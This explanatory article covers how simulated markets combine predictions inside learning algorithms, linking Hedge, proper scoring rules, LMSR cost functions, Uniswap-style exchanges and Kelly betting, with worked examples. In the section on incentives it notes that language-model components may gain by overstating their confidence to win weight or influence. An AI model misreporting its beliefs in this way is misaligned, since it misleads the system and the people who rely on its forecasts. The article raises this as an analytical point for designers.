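# Market mechanisms for combining predictions and decisions inside learning algorithms

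## What is a market inside a learning algorithm?

Many machine learning systems contain several parts, called *components*, that each make a prediction or propose an action. A component can be a fixed rule, a trained model, or an agent built on a large language model. A rule called the *aggregator* turns the components' reports into one prediction or action. In some systems the aggregator is a simulated market. The components trade contracts, place bets or bid in auctions with play money, and the resulting prices or balances determine how much each component influences the result.

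The idea is fairly old. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) traces the closest ancestors of its system to John Holland's 1985 "bucket brigade", in which rules bid for the right to act and each winner pays the previous winner. Neural networks later displaced this line of work. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) argues that language models are a good reason to revive it.

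The simplest way to combine predictions is to average them, which requires no market. Suppose components A, B and C estimate the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Their average is about 0.57. Equal weights are sensible when nothing is known about the components, but after a month of forecasts, the weights should change to reflect how accurate each component has been. How to change them is a standard problem in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which data arrive one round at a time and the algorithm must choose its output before seeing each outcome.

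### Prediction with expert advice

In this problem an *expert* is any source of advice whose losses the algorithm compares. It need not be skilled. A single input feature can be an expert, and so can a person. Chen and Wortman Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, set out the standard version, in which every round runs as follows:

1. The algorithm holds a weight for each expert. The weights are never negative and they sum to one.
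2. The experts report, and the algorithm combines their reports using the weights.
3. The outcome arrives, and each expert receives a loss between 0 and 1.
4. The algorithm receives the weighted average of those losses as its own loss, adds each expert's loss to a running total, and computes new weights.

The theory makes no statistical assumption about the losses; an adversary may choose them. Under those terms nobody can promise a small total loss, since all the experts may be bad. The usual yardstick is therefore *regret*, the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight:

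$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i} w_{i,t}\,\ell_{i,t} \;-\; \min_i L_{i,T}$$

Here $w_{i,t}$ is the weight of expert $i$ in round $t$, $\ell_{i,t}$ is its loss in that round, and $L_{i,T}$ is its total loss over all $T$ rounds. An algorithm has "no regret" if its regret per round shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on.

The best-known algorithm with this property is *Hedge*. It multiplies each expert's weight by an exponential of its negative loss, so that after $t$ rounds

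$$w_{i,t+1} = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_{j,t}}}$$

where $L_{i,t}$ is expert $i$'s total loss so far and $\eta$, the learning rate, controls how fast the weights react. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) credits Hedge to Freund and Schapire, who generalized Littlestone and Warmuth's Weighted Majority algorithm, and many authors use the two names interchangeably. The formula above starts all experts equal. A designer with a favorite can start it with a larger weight.

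Take the three rain forecasters, let them repeat the same reports for two days, and let the loss be the squared distance between the report and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry). With $\eta = 1$, Hedge gives:

| Component | Report | Loss on day 1 (rain) | Weight on day 2 | Loss on day 2 (dry) | Weight on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
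| C | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The combined forecast moves from 0.57 to 0.64 after the rain and back to 0.55 after the dry day. Over the two days the algorithm's loss is 0.27 + 0.48 = 0.75. The best expert in hindsight is B, with 0.52, although B was not the best on either day. Regret is about 0.23. (The averaged forecast does somewhat better than this accounting suggests. On day 1 a forecast of 0.57 has a squared error of 0.19, against the 0.27 that the theory charges, because 0.27 is the average loss from following one expert picked at random by weight.)

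How large can the regret get? The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a short proof that follows one quantity, the sum of $e^{-\eta L_i}$ over all $K$ experts. Every time the algorithm suffers a loss, this sum has to shrink by a corresponding factor. But the sum can never fall below the best expert's own term. Putting the two facts together bounds the expected regret by $\ln K/\eta + \eta T/2$, and the best choice of $\eta$ turns that into

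$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \sqrt{2T\ln K}$$

For three experts and 100 days, the bound is about 15, or 0.15 per day. For 10,000 days, it is about 0.015 per day. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts. With 1,000 experts instead of three, the 100-day bound rises only from 15 to 37. The recommended learning rate for three experts over 100 days is about 0.15, so the rate of 1 in the table makes the weights change far too sharply for serious use.

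No algorithm can do much better than Hedge in the worst case. If fair coin flips decide every loss, any algorithm loses $T/2$ on average, while the luckiest of the $K$ experts loses about $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}T\ln K}$ less. This difference is half of Hedge's bound, and a tighter analysis closes most of the gap. A market can therefore beat Hedge only on some measure other than worst-case regret against the best single expert.

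### Proper scoring rules

The table uses squared loss because, under some other losses, a component can lower its expected loss by reporting a number other than its *belief*, the probability that its own calculation produces. Suppose the loss were the absolute difference between report and outcome, and B's belief were 0.6. B's expected loss would be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 if it reported 0.6, but only 0.40 if it exaggerated and reported 1.

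A *proper scoring rule* removes this incentive: the forecaster's expected payment is highest when it reports its true belief. If no other report does equally well, the rule is *strictly* proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the problem to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way to score weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not play. They also warn that the literature uses two sign conventions, with some authors maximizing a reward and others minimizing a penalty. As penalties, the two standard rules for a yes-or-no event are

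- the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the reported probability and $y$ is 1 or 0;
- the logarithmic score, $-\ln$ of the probability that the report gave to whatever happened.

B can check both. With a belief of 0.6, an honest report has an expected Brier penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Inflating the report to 0.9 raises that to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. The difference is 0.09, the square of the 0.3 error in B's report. Under the Brier score, a misreport always raises the expected penalty by the square of its size. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is 0.67 for the honest report and 0.98 for the inflated one.

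The Brier penalty never exceeds 1 for a yes-or-no event, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite for a forecaster that gave zero probability to what happened. Logarithmic losses are therefore not confined to the 0-to-1 range that the Hedge bound assumes. Engineers often cap the penalty by putting a floor under the probability. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events with scores of this kind as rewards, includes a proof that the floored version is no longer proper. Suppose the floor is 0.01 and the forecaster's belief is 0.005. If the event happens, reporting 0.005 and reporting 0 incur the same penalty, because the floor applies to both. If it doesn't happen, reporting 0 scores slightly better, so the forecaster gets a better expected score by reporting 0 than by reporting its true belief.

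The choice of proper scoring rule also matters. Properness guarantees only that the perfect forecast scores best, so two proper rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

### Internal and external markets

A market is *internal* to a learning system when its money is simulated, the system's designer writes its rules, and its output is the system's own prediction or action. *An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification* (Barbu and Lay, 2011) describes one. It imitates the Iowa Electronic Market, a real exchange where people trade contracts on elections, but its participants are pieces of code. Each has a budget and a betting function, written by the designer, that sets what share of the budget to bet on each possible answer at each possible price. For each case to be classified, the program finds the price at which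 the money taken in equals the money paid out, whichever answer is right. The classifier uses that price as its probability estimate. Once the right answer is known, the program redistributes money among the budgets and moves to the next case.

Learning agents also trade on real exchanges, which differs from running a market inside a learning algorithm. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six leading language models 10,000 dollars each to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges for contracts on real-world events. Over 57 days in early 2026, all six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi. Their trades were too small to move prices, so the prices reflected other people's opinions, and nobody combined the six models' predictions into one forecast. Here the exchange served to test the models, but it can also be a source of income. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public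 brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, describes an investing app whose AI agents turn a customer's instructions into fixed trading rules and execute them on Kalshi.

Trading profit is also a poorer measure of forecasting than a proper score. *Foresight Arena* (2026), *Foresight Arena* (2026)

One benchmark for AI forecasting agents uses the Brier score because an agent cannot improve its expected score by misreporting its beliefs, whereas it can raise its profit by betting heavily on near-certain events, regardless of how well it predicts.

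Some systems are borderline cases. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026), language models stake wagers on their answers, and the wagers are used as weights. The designer writes the rules and the output is one combined prediction, so the market is internal. But the models may be services that belong to separate companies, which could care about the payments for their own reasons.

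### Three designs

**Prices as weights.** An automated market maker is a fixed formula that always quotes prices and accepts trades, so a buyer never has to wait for a seller. It offers one contract per possible outcome. A contract pays one dollar if its outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, and buying it pushes its price up. The prices are never negative and sum to one, as weights do. Chen and Wortman Vaughan's *Connections Between Markets and Learning* matches each expert to an outcome rather than to a trader. The outcome's price is the expert's weight, and the trades are the losses, so nobody is trading to make money. For the rain forecasters, the market maker would list one contract each on A, B and C, all priced at a third. C's loss of 0.64 on the rainy day is recorded as a sale of 0.64 C contracts, which lowers C's price. With the most popular pricing formula, Robin Hanson's logarithmic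 market scoring rule, the prices are exactly Hedge's weights.

**Bettors with wealth.** In the second design, the components themselves trade. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies predictors that each stake part of their wealth for or against an event, depending on whether their own probability is above or below the market price. If they stake so as to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth (Kelly betting), the price that balances the bets is the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. If A, B and C have equal wealth, the price is again 0.57. A bets heavily on rain, B bets a little on it, and C bets against it. If it rains, C's stake goes to A and B, and the next price gives more weight to A's probability. Each bettor is an expert whose weight is its share of the total wealth and whose loss is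 the logarithmic score, taken as lost money.

The third design is **an auction for the right to act**. At each step the components bid, the highest bidder acts, and its action changes the situation that the next bidders face. In the basic version that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe, the winner pays its bid to the previous winner, keeps any reward that its action earns, and then collects the next winner's bid. A component that cleans up radar images can therefore earn money without making forecasts, provided that a forecasting component will pay for clean images. Chang and colleagues instead use a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid. *Economy of Minds* (2026) uses language-model agents that share one frozen model but have different prompts. Each agent has a condition for when it may act, a fixed bid and a balance.

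In an auction, each bidder corresponds to an expert, and its bid, which its wealth may cap, is the closest equivalent of a weight. The highest bidder gets all the influence for that step. A bidder's loss is what it paid minus what it earned back. The match with expert advice is looser here for two reasons. First, only the winner acts, so the algorithm never observes what the losing bidders would have achieved. This is called bandit feedback in online learning, and the standard adaptation of Hedge to it has a regret bound that is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$. Second, each action changes what comes next, so a bidder's loss depends on who acts after it, and the expert setting does not model this dependence.

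### Two questions about any internal market

A market sometimes adds nothing to an ordinary weighted average. Barbu and Lay prove that if every component bets a fixed share of its budget, split according to its own probabilities and regardless of the price, then the market price is the budget-weighted average of those probabilities. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, is such a market with equal budgets. Any difference in the combined forecast must come from bets that respond to the price, from components that don't bet on cases they have no information about, or from the way money moves between rounds. Barbu and Lay found gains from these sources. In a test on finding lymph nodes in CT scans, their market raised the detection rate of an established method from 79.6% to 81.2% at the same rate of false alarms, a real improvement but a small one given the added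 complexity.

*What incentives does the market give its components?* A betting function that the designer wrote and froze cannot respond to incentives, but a component that training has shaped to gain wealth or influence can, and so can the owner of an outside service. Luo and colleagues point out that if a model's stated confidence sets its weight, independent services have a reason to overstate it. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster that aims only to maximize its expected score has no reason to misreport a single forecast in a single round. But components in a market may also profit from their weight in later rounds, from a rival's losses, or from the action the system takes based on their report.

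## Why does an automated market maker behave like an online learner?

The prices of Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) follow the same formula as Hedge's weights. More generally, any automated market maker yields a learning algorithm with low regret if it can lose only a limited amount of money and its prices move gradually.

### Market scoring rules

An ordinary scoring rule pays one forecaster. A *market scoring rule* spreads the payment over many forecasters who arrive one after another. The market displays a current probability for each outcome, and any trader may replace the displayed forecast $p$ with a new one, $p'$. If outcome $i$ then occurs, the trader receives

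$$s_i(p') - s_i(p)$$

where $s_i(p)$ is the score of forecast $p$ when the outcome is $i$. Each trader thus collects the score of its own forecast and pays the score of the one before it. In the LMSR the score is $b\ln p_i$, where $b$ is a positive number that the designer chooses, so the trader's payoff is $b\ln(p'_i/p_i)$.

Suppose a market on whether it will rain tomorrow opens at 0.5 with $b=1$. Forecaster A raises the probability to 0.9, and B then lowers it to 0.6.

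| | Change in forecast | Payoff if it rains | Payoff if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| B | 0.9 to 0.6 | −0.41 | 1.39 |
| Total paid by the market maker | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.18 | −0.22 |

A's forecast of 0.9 enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Every other forecast except the first and the last cancels in the same way, however many traders take part, so the market maker pays only the final score minus the opening score. If the market opens with equal probabilities on $N$ outcomes, the market maker pays the most when the final forecast gives probability 1 to what happened. It then pays $b\ln 1 - b\ln(1/N) = b\ln N$, or about 0.69 for two outcomes and $b=1$.

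B cannot control the forecast it replaces, so it can only try to maximize its own expected score. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, it does this by moving the market to its belief. If B's belief is 0.6, it expects to gain 0.31 by moving the market to 0.6, but only 0.29 by overshooting to 0.5. This assumes that B is *myopic*, meaning it cares only about the payoff from this trade.

### Cost functions

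Most prediction markets sell contracts instead of asking traders for a full forecast. Let $q_i$ be the number of contracts on outcome $i$ that the market maker has sold so far. A *cost function* $C$ turns these quantities into an amount of money, and a trader who buys a bundle $r$ pays $C(q+r)-C(q)$. Negative entries in the bundle stand for sales. For the LMSR,

$$C(q) = b\ln\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{q_j/b}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}$$

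The price $p_i$ is the slope of $C$ in the direction of contract $i$, which is the cost per contract of a very small purchase.

A can make the same move as before by buying 2.20 rain contracts, which cost 1.61 dollars under this formula. A gains 2.20 − 1.61 = 0.59 dollars if it rains and loses 1.61 dollars if it stays dry, as in the table. Chen and Wortman Vaughan prove the general result that every market scoring rule that uses a strictly proper rule with smooth scores has a matching cost function, and that traders earn the same profits under both as long as no price is zero.

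A usable cost function must keep prices nonnegative and make them sum to one, or traders could profit without risk. One contract on each outcome always pays $1 in total, so if the full set cost $0.95, a trader could buy it and gain $0.05.

### Convex duality and the regularizer

The simplest learning rule, Follow the Leader, puts all the weight on the expert with the lowest total loss so far. It can fail badly when the lead keeps changing. For example, two experts might have losses of 0.5 and 0 in the first round, 0 and 1 in the second, 1 and 0 in the third, and so on in alternation. Follow the Leader then loses 1 in every round after the first, while either expert alone loses about half as much on average, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

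*Follow the Regularized Leader* avoids this by adding a penalty that keeps the weights from jumping. It chooses the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_i w_i L_i + \frac{1}{\eta}R(w)$$

where $L_i$ is expert $i$'s total loss so far, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the penalty $R$ is the *regularizer*. Hedge is the case $R(w)=\sum_i w_i\ln w_i$, the negative of the entropy. This penalty is lowest when all weights are equal and highest when one expert has everything.

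The link to markets comes from convex duality. One can describe a bowl-shaped curve by listing its points, or by listing its tangent lines. For the second description, it is enough to know, for every slope, the height at which the tangent with that slope crosses the vertical axis. The *conjugate* of a function is this list of heights with the signs reversed. The slopes of a cost function are prices, so its conjugate assigns one number $R(p)$ to every possible set of prices, and

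$$C(q) = \max_p\Big\{\sum_i p_i q_i - R(p)\Big\}$$

The market maker quotes the prices $p$ that achieve this maximum. Suppose each $q_i$ equals $-\varepsilon L_i$, as if the market maker had bought $\varepsilon$ contracts for every unit of expert $i$'s loss. The quoted prices then maximize $-\varepsilon\sum_i p_iL_i - R(p)$, or equivalently minimize $\sum_i p_iL_i + R(p)/\varepsilon$. Follow the Regularized Leader chooses its weights by this same minimization, with the conjugate of the cost function as regularizer.

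For the LMSR, the conjugate $R$ is $b\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, which is Hedge's penalty multiplied by $b$. It ranges from $-b\ln N$ when all prices are equal to 0 when one price is 1. The width of this range, $b\ln N$, is the market maker's worst-case monetary loss. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2013), in *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning*, prove that in general the worst-case loss is exactly the highest value of $R$ when one outcome is certain minus the lowest value of $R$ anywhere.

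$R(p)$ is also the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief $p$ under the corresponding scoring rule. Apart from technical conditions, choosing a strictly proper scoring rule, choosing a convex cost function and choosing a regularizer are therefore equivalent.

### From bounded loss to low regret

Chen and Wortman Vaughan's main theorem needs two numbers. The first, $B$, is a limit on the market maker's worst-case loss. The second, $\phi$, measures how fast prices can move: add up the absolute rates at which each price responds to sales of each contract, and the total must never exceed $\phi$. The learning algorithm then runs a simulated market:

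1. Create one contract for each expert.
2. At the start of a round, read the contract prices and use them as the experts' weights.
3. When the losses arrive, sell $\varepsilon\ell_i$ contracts on each expert $i$ to the market maker, where $\ell_i$ is that expert's loss and $\varepsilon$ is a small fixed number.

Let $L_A$ be the algorithm's total loss after $T$ rounds and $L^*$ that of the best expert. The best expert's contract has the highest quantity, $-\varepsilon L^*$. The market maker's loss can never exceed $B$, whichever contract turns out to pay, so

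$$-\varepsilon L^* - \big[C(q_T)-C(0)\big] \le B$$

The bracket is the net amount of money that the market maker has collected. It is negative here, because the market maker has only bought. If prices stood still during each trade, the bracket would be exactly $-\varepsilon L_A$, since the algorithm's loss is the average of the experts' losses with the prices as weights. Prices do move during a trade, but the resulting error is at most $\varepsilon^2\phi/2$ per round. Substituting and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives

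$$L_A - L^* \le \frac{B}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon\phi T}{2}$$

The two terms are equal when $\varepsilon=\sqrt{2B/(\phi T)}$, and regret is then at most $\sqrt{2B\phi T}$. Setting $\varepsilon$ this way requires knowing $T$ in advance. A designer who doesn't know $T$ can restart the algorithm over periods of exponentially growing length, which multiplies the regret bound by at most $\ln T$.

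For the LMSR, $B=b\ln N$ and $\phi=2/b$. The $b$ cancels, and what remains is a regret bound for Hedge:

$$L_A - L^* \le 2\sqrt{T\ln N}$$

With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 303, or 0.03 per round. This is $\sqrt 2$ times the bound from the standard proof for Hedge, $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, which is about 215. The market bound is looser because $\phi$ is a crude measure of price movement. For the LMSR, the error per round is at most $\varepsilon^2/(8b)$, rather than the $\varepsilon^2/b$ allowed by the theorem. With the smaller figure, the same argument gives $\sqrt{\tfrac12 T\ln N}$, about 107.

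The first formal result went in the opposite direction, from learner to market maker. Chen and Wortman Vaughan credit Chen, Fortnow and colleagues with showing in 2008 that Hedge's regret bound implies the LMSR's loss limit of $b\ln N$.

### One update in both readings

In one example, three experts start with equal weights, their first-round losses are 0, 0.5 and 1, and $b$, $\varepsilon$ and the learning rate all equal 1.

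| Expert | Loss | Hedge: $e^{-\text{loss}}$ | Market: contracts outstanding | New weight and new price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.61 | −0.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.37 | −1 | 0.19 |

Hedge divides each entry of the third column by their sum, 1.97. The LMSR price formula performs the same division.

The market maker's prices match the algorithm's weights exactly, but its payment only approximates the algorithm's loss. The algorithm's loss for the round is 0.5, the plain average of the three losses. The market maker pays only $\ln 3-\ln 1.97=0.42$ for the 1.5 contracts it buys, because their prices fall as it buys them. The gap of 0.08 is the error term in the proof, and Abernethy and colleagues identify it as the one real difference between the two systems. If the market maker traded at the price posted before each trade, however large the trade, its payment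 would equal the algorithm's loss. Real market makers don't do this, because a trader could then buy an unlimited number of contracts at a stale price.

### Liquidity as an inverse learning rate

In the LMSR, the learning rate is $\eta=\varepsilon/b$, or $1/b$ if each unit of loss corresponds to one contract. Raising $b$ from 1 to 10 makes the market ten times as liquid, so the sales in the table move the prices only to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. Hedge gives the same weights with a learning rate of 0.1.

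With $\varepsilon=1$, the regret bound becomes $b\ln N + T/b$, so setting the liquidity $b$ too high or too low makes the bound worse. The first term grows with $b$ because a deep market is slow to shift weight toward a good expert, while the second shrinks because a shallow market shifts weight too much after each round. For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is smallest when $b$ is about 66, where each term is about 152.

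Operators of real prediction markets face a similar choice, but with real money. Consider a two-outcome LMSR at a price of 0.5 that trades only whole contracts. With $b=1$, buying one contract costs 0.62 and selling one brings in 0.38. A trader whose belief lies between those figures has no reason to trade, so that belief never affects the price. With $b=10$, the two figures are 0.51 and 0.49, but the worst-case loss rises from 0.69 to 6.93. Abernethy and colleagues define a market's depth by how gently its cost function curves, and prove that for every market maker of this type, the worst-case loss must grow at least in proportion to depth. Inside a learning algorithm, the money is simulated and nobody bears the loss, but high liquidity slows adaptation.

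The shape of the regularizer matters as well as its scale. The quadratic scoring rule, a relative of the Brier score, has the regularizer $b\sum_i p_i^2$, and its market corresponds to online gradient descent, another standard learning algorithm. In the three-expert example it moves the prices to 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08. If the same losses occur again, the third price falls to exactly zero, whereas under the LMSR it would still be 0.09. Abernethy and colleagues consider it a defect in a market if prices can get stuck at zero or one. At a price of one, a trader would pay a dollar for the chance to win a dollar. Entropy avoids the problem because its slope becomes infinite as a price approaches zero, and its value stays finite, which limits the market maker's loss. The LMSR also has a smaller regret bound. Chen and Wortman Vaughan obtain $N\sqrt T$ for the quadratic version, which is 1,000 in the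 case where Hedge's bound was 303.

*Learning in Random Utility Models via Online Decision Problems* (Melo, 2022) derives the same family of algorithms from economics. In a random utility model, a person adds a random shock to the value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. The average of that highest total is a convex function of the options' values, and its slope with respect to each value is the probability of choosing that option, so it serves as a cost function. The most common such model, multinomial logit, gives Hedge's weights. In nested logit, options in the same group have correlated shocks, and Melo derives the matching regularizer. This could help a designer whose components include groups of near-copies, because Hedge starts every copy with a full share of the weight, while a grouped regularizer can limit the extra weight a group gets from its size.

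### Markets with too many outcomes to list

A race among ten horses has 3,628,800 possible finishing orders, and an LMSR with one contract for each would need that many prices. Even if the market offers fewer contracts, on simple bets such as "horse 4 finishes second", computing their exact prices from an LMSR over all the orders is #P-hard, a class of counting problems with no known efficient method.

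Abernethy and colleagues start from the contracts on offer and build a market maker to suit them. They require that splitting a purchase into parts never changes its total cost, that prices always exist, that buying a bundle never lowers its price, that no trade guarantees a profit, and that traders can move prices arbitrarily close to any consistent belief. These conditions force the market maker to use a convex cost function. They also determine which price vectors it can reach. Apart from some boundary cases, these are the vectors of expected contract payoffs under all possible probability distributions over the outcomes. The designer then picks a regularizer on this set, and an optimization routine computes the prices.

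For bets on which of ten horses finishes in which position, the prices form a 10-by-10 table whose rows and columns each sum to one. These 100 numbers replace 3.6 million prices, one for each finishing order. With an entropy regularizer, the worst-case loss is $bn\ln n$ for $n$ horses, or $23b$ for ten, compared with $15b$ for the full LMSR. The method also works with infinitely many outcomes. In another example, three contracts, one per coordinate, cover every point on Earth where a falling satellite might land.

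For some sets of bets, such as bets that one horse will beat another, the region of consistent prices is too complicated to describe. Abernethy and colleagues let prices for these bets range over a larger and simpler region. This allows inconsistent prices, and a trader who found them could make a guaranteed profit. But the market maker's worst-case loss does not rise, and finding the inconsistencies is in general computationally hard for the traders too.

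These results also apply to learning because Follow the Regularized Leader works on any such region. An algorithm that learns to rank ten items can keep the 10-by-10 table instead of a weight for every ranking, if a ranking's loss is the sum of separate losses for each item's position.

### Exchanges without a currency

Cryptocurrency exchanges developed their own automated market makers for swapping one asset for another. In a *constant-function market maker*, the exchange holds reserves $x$ of several assets and accepts any trade that leaves a chosen function $\psi(x)$ unchanged. The best-known example, Uniswap, uses $\psi(x)=\sqrt{x_1x_2}$ for two assets. A trader who takes out some of the first asset must put in enough of the second to keep the product $x_1x_2$ constant.

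Earlier authors treated prediction markets and these exchanges as merely analogous, because only prediction markets need cash. *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2023) proves that they are equivalent. The main step is to remove the cash. A set of contracts, one on each outcome, always pays one dollar in total, so it can replace a dollar. A trader who owes 0.62 dollars for a rain contract can instead hand over 0.62 of a rain contract and 0.62 of a dry contract. The trader has then swapped 0.62 dry contracts for 0.38 rain contracts. Every trade becomes a swap that leaves the cost function $C$ unchanged, so setting $\psi(x)=-C(-x)$ turns the prediction market into an exchange. The minus signs are needed because $C$ is a function of what the market maker has sold and $\psi$ is a function of what it holds.

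The conversion also works in reverse. If Uniswap starts with $k$ units of each asset, its cost function is

$$C(q)=\tfrac12\Big(q_1+q_2+\sqrt{4k^2+(q_1-q_2)^2}\Big)$$

Under this formula, the market maker can lose at most $k$, and the price-movement constant $\phi$ is $1/k$. By Chen and Wortman Vaughan's theorem, Uniswap is therefore a learning algorithm for two experts with regret of at most $\sqrt{2T}$. Over 10,000 rounds that bound is 141, compared with 118 for a two-outcome LMSR by the same calculation. Uniswap also leaves more weight than Hedge on an expert that is far behind. An expert that trails by $10k$ in total loss keeps about 1% of the weight, whereas Hedge with $b=k$ would leave it less than 0.01%.

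Frongillo and colleagues also show that four requirements for a good exchange lead to this design. Traders must be able to swap any asset for any other, nobody may get something for nothing, splitting a trade must not help, and repeating a trade must not improve its rate. From given starting reserves, an exchange meets all four exactly when its trades keep some increasing, concave function of the reserves constant. Every such exchange has an associated proper scoring rule, even if it was not designed for forecasting. An exchange built by the simple conversion from a prediction market can run out of an asset, so Frongillo and colleagues give a second construction that prevents this by tying liquidity to the reserves.

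### Learning the liquidity itself

A fixed $b$ has the same drawback as a fixed learning rate, since the best value depends on conditions that change. Earlier work let liquidity grow with the volume of trade, but it could never fall again. Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning*, treat each of several liquidity levels as an expert and let a learning algorithm weight them. The market maker blends the corresponding cost functions $C_k$ into one:

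$$C(q;w)=\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{k=1}^{M} w_k\,e^{\beta C_k(q)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of levels and $\beta$ controls how strongly the blend favors the level with the highest cost. A level does badly, and tends to lose weight, when trades move its prices a lot or when its possible payout grows large.

Changing the weights between trades can lower the blended cost function, and a trader could then submit an empty order and receive money for it. Nueve and colleagues add a fee equal to the largest drop that the update could cause anywhere, which restores the guarantee against free profits. The worst-case loss is still limited. It exceeds that of the most exposed level by about $\ln M/\beta$, which is a small increase unless $\beta$ is small.

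Nueve and colleagues' learning guarantee compares the market with the best sequence of liquidity levels in hindsight, allowing a limited number of switches. Regret grows like $\sqrt{T\ln T}$, but only if one level clearly dominates in each period after a short adjustment phase. In a simulation with two levels, liquidity fell when traders kept buying the same side and rose when small trades canceled out, as intended. The only evidence comes from such simulations, and it remains open how traders would behave once they understood that their orders change the liquidity.

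### Pricing combinations of events

A *parlay* pays only if several events all happen. Twenty yes-or-no events have $2^{20}$, or about a million, joint outcomes. The exchange Kalshi prices parlays by asking dealers for quotes, which is expensive for customers. In *ParlayMarket*, Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) measured an average gap between buying and selling prices of 11.9 cents in 549 combination markets on Kalshi, compared with 5.1 cents in 999 single-event markets of similar size. Multiplying the single-event prices together gives the wrong price when the events are correlated. If two events each have probability 0.5 and nearly always occur together, the parlay is worth almost 0.5, but the product is 0.25. An informed trader could keep buying at 0.25, and nothing in the system would correct the error.

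Rana and colleagues' market maker keeps one shared model of all the events, with a parameter for each event and one for each pair, or 210 parameters for 20 events. Every price comes from this model, so prices are consistent in principle. After each trade, the market maker takes the trader's implied probability as a training target and updates the parameters with a gradient descent step, which also shifts the prices of related contracts. This makes the learning explicit, whereas in the LMSR it is implicit in the price formula.

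The prices converge toward the best model that uses only pairwise relationships, so they cannot capture dependence that appears only among three or more events at once. The initial loss from learning grows with the square of the number of events. Rana and colleagues show that no market maker can do better in the worst case, because the number of separate correlations to learn may grow just as fast.

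The guarantee is weaker than the LMSR's in two ways. The bound on total loss grows by a small amount with each further trade, while the LMSR's limit of $b\ln N$ holds for any number of trades. The bound also covers only expected loss, and it assumes that traders know the true probabilities or observe them with random noise. A trader who deliberately pushed the model in a false direction would break this assumption.

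### The experts are contracts, not traders

The experts in Chen and Wortman Vaughan's theorem are the contracts, as they warn, so the theorem does not guarantee that a market does nearly as well as its best trader. Inside a learning algorithm, the data determine every trade, so the designer could get the same result by running Follow the Regularized Leader directly. The market version cannot improve the predictions, but it provides a way to construct regularizers and an interpretation of the learning rate.

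Chen and Wortman Vaughan suggest that the theorem may help explain why prices in markets with real traders forecast well, since the market maker learns from trades as an algorithm learns from training data. This explanation is weak because the guarantee holds for every sequence of trades, including those of confused traders or a manipulator, so it cannot show that the final prices are accurate. The theorem also proves nothing about traders' incentives, which come from the scoring rule behind the cost function. That rule rewards honesty only from myopic traders.

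The market maker also keeps no record of who traded, so a trader who has always been wrong can move the price as far as one who has always been right by spending the same amount. Past accuracy affects the price only when each trader's budget limits its bets.

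## What happens when predictors bet their own wealth?

When components bet against one another from limited balances, the accurate ones grow richer and so move the price more. The experts here are the traders rather than the contracts, and each trader's weight is its share of the total wealth.

### Kelly betting

Suppose that a contract paying one dollar if it rains costs $m$ dollars, and that a component's belief in rain is $p$, which is higher than $m$. Staking its whole wealth would maximize its expected wealth, but a component that always does this goes bankrupt at its first mistake. Kelly betting maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth instead. A component that stakes a fraction $f$ multiplies its wealth by $1+f(1-m)/m$ if it rains and by $1-f$ if it stays dry, so it maximizes

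$$p\,\ln\!\Big(1+f\,\frac{1-m}{m}\Big)+(1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

The derivative is zero at $f=(p-m)/(1-m)$. If $p$ is below $m$, the component buys dry contracts at a price of $1-m$, and the same calculation gives a stake of $(m-p)/m$. With probability 1, a Kelly bettor grows richer in the limit of many bets than an otherwise identical bettor who uses another strategy.

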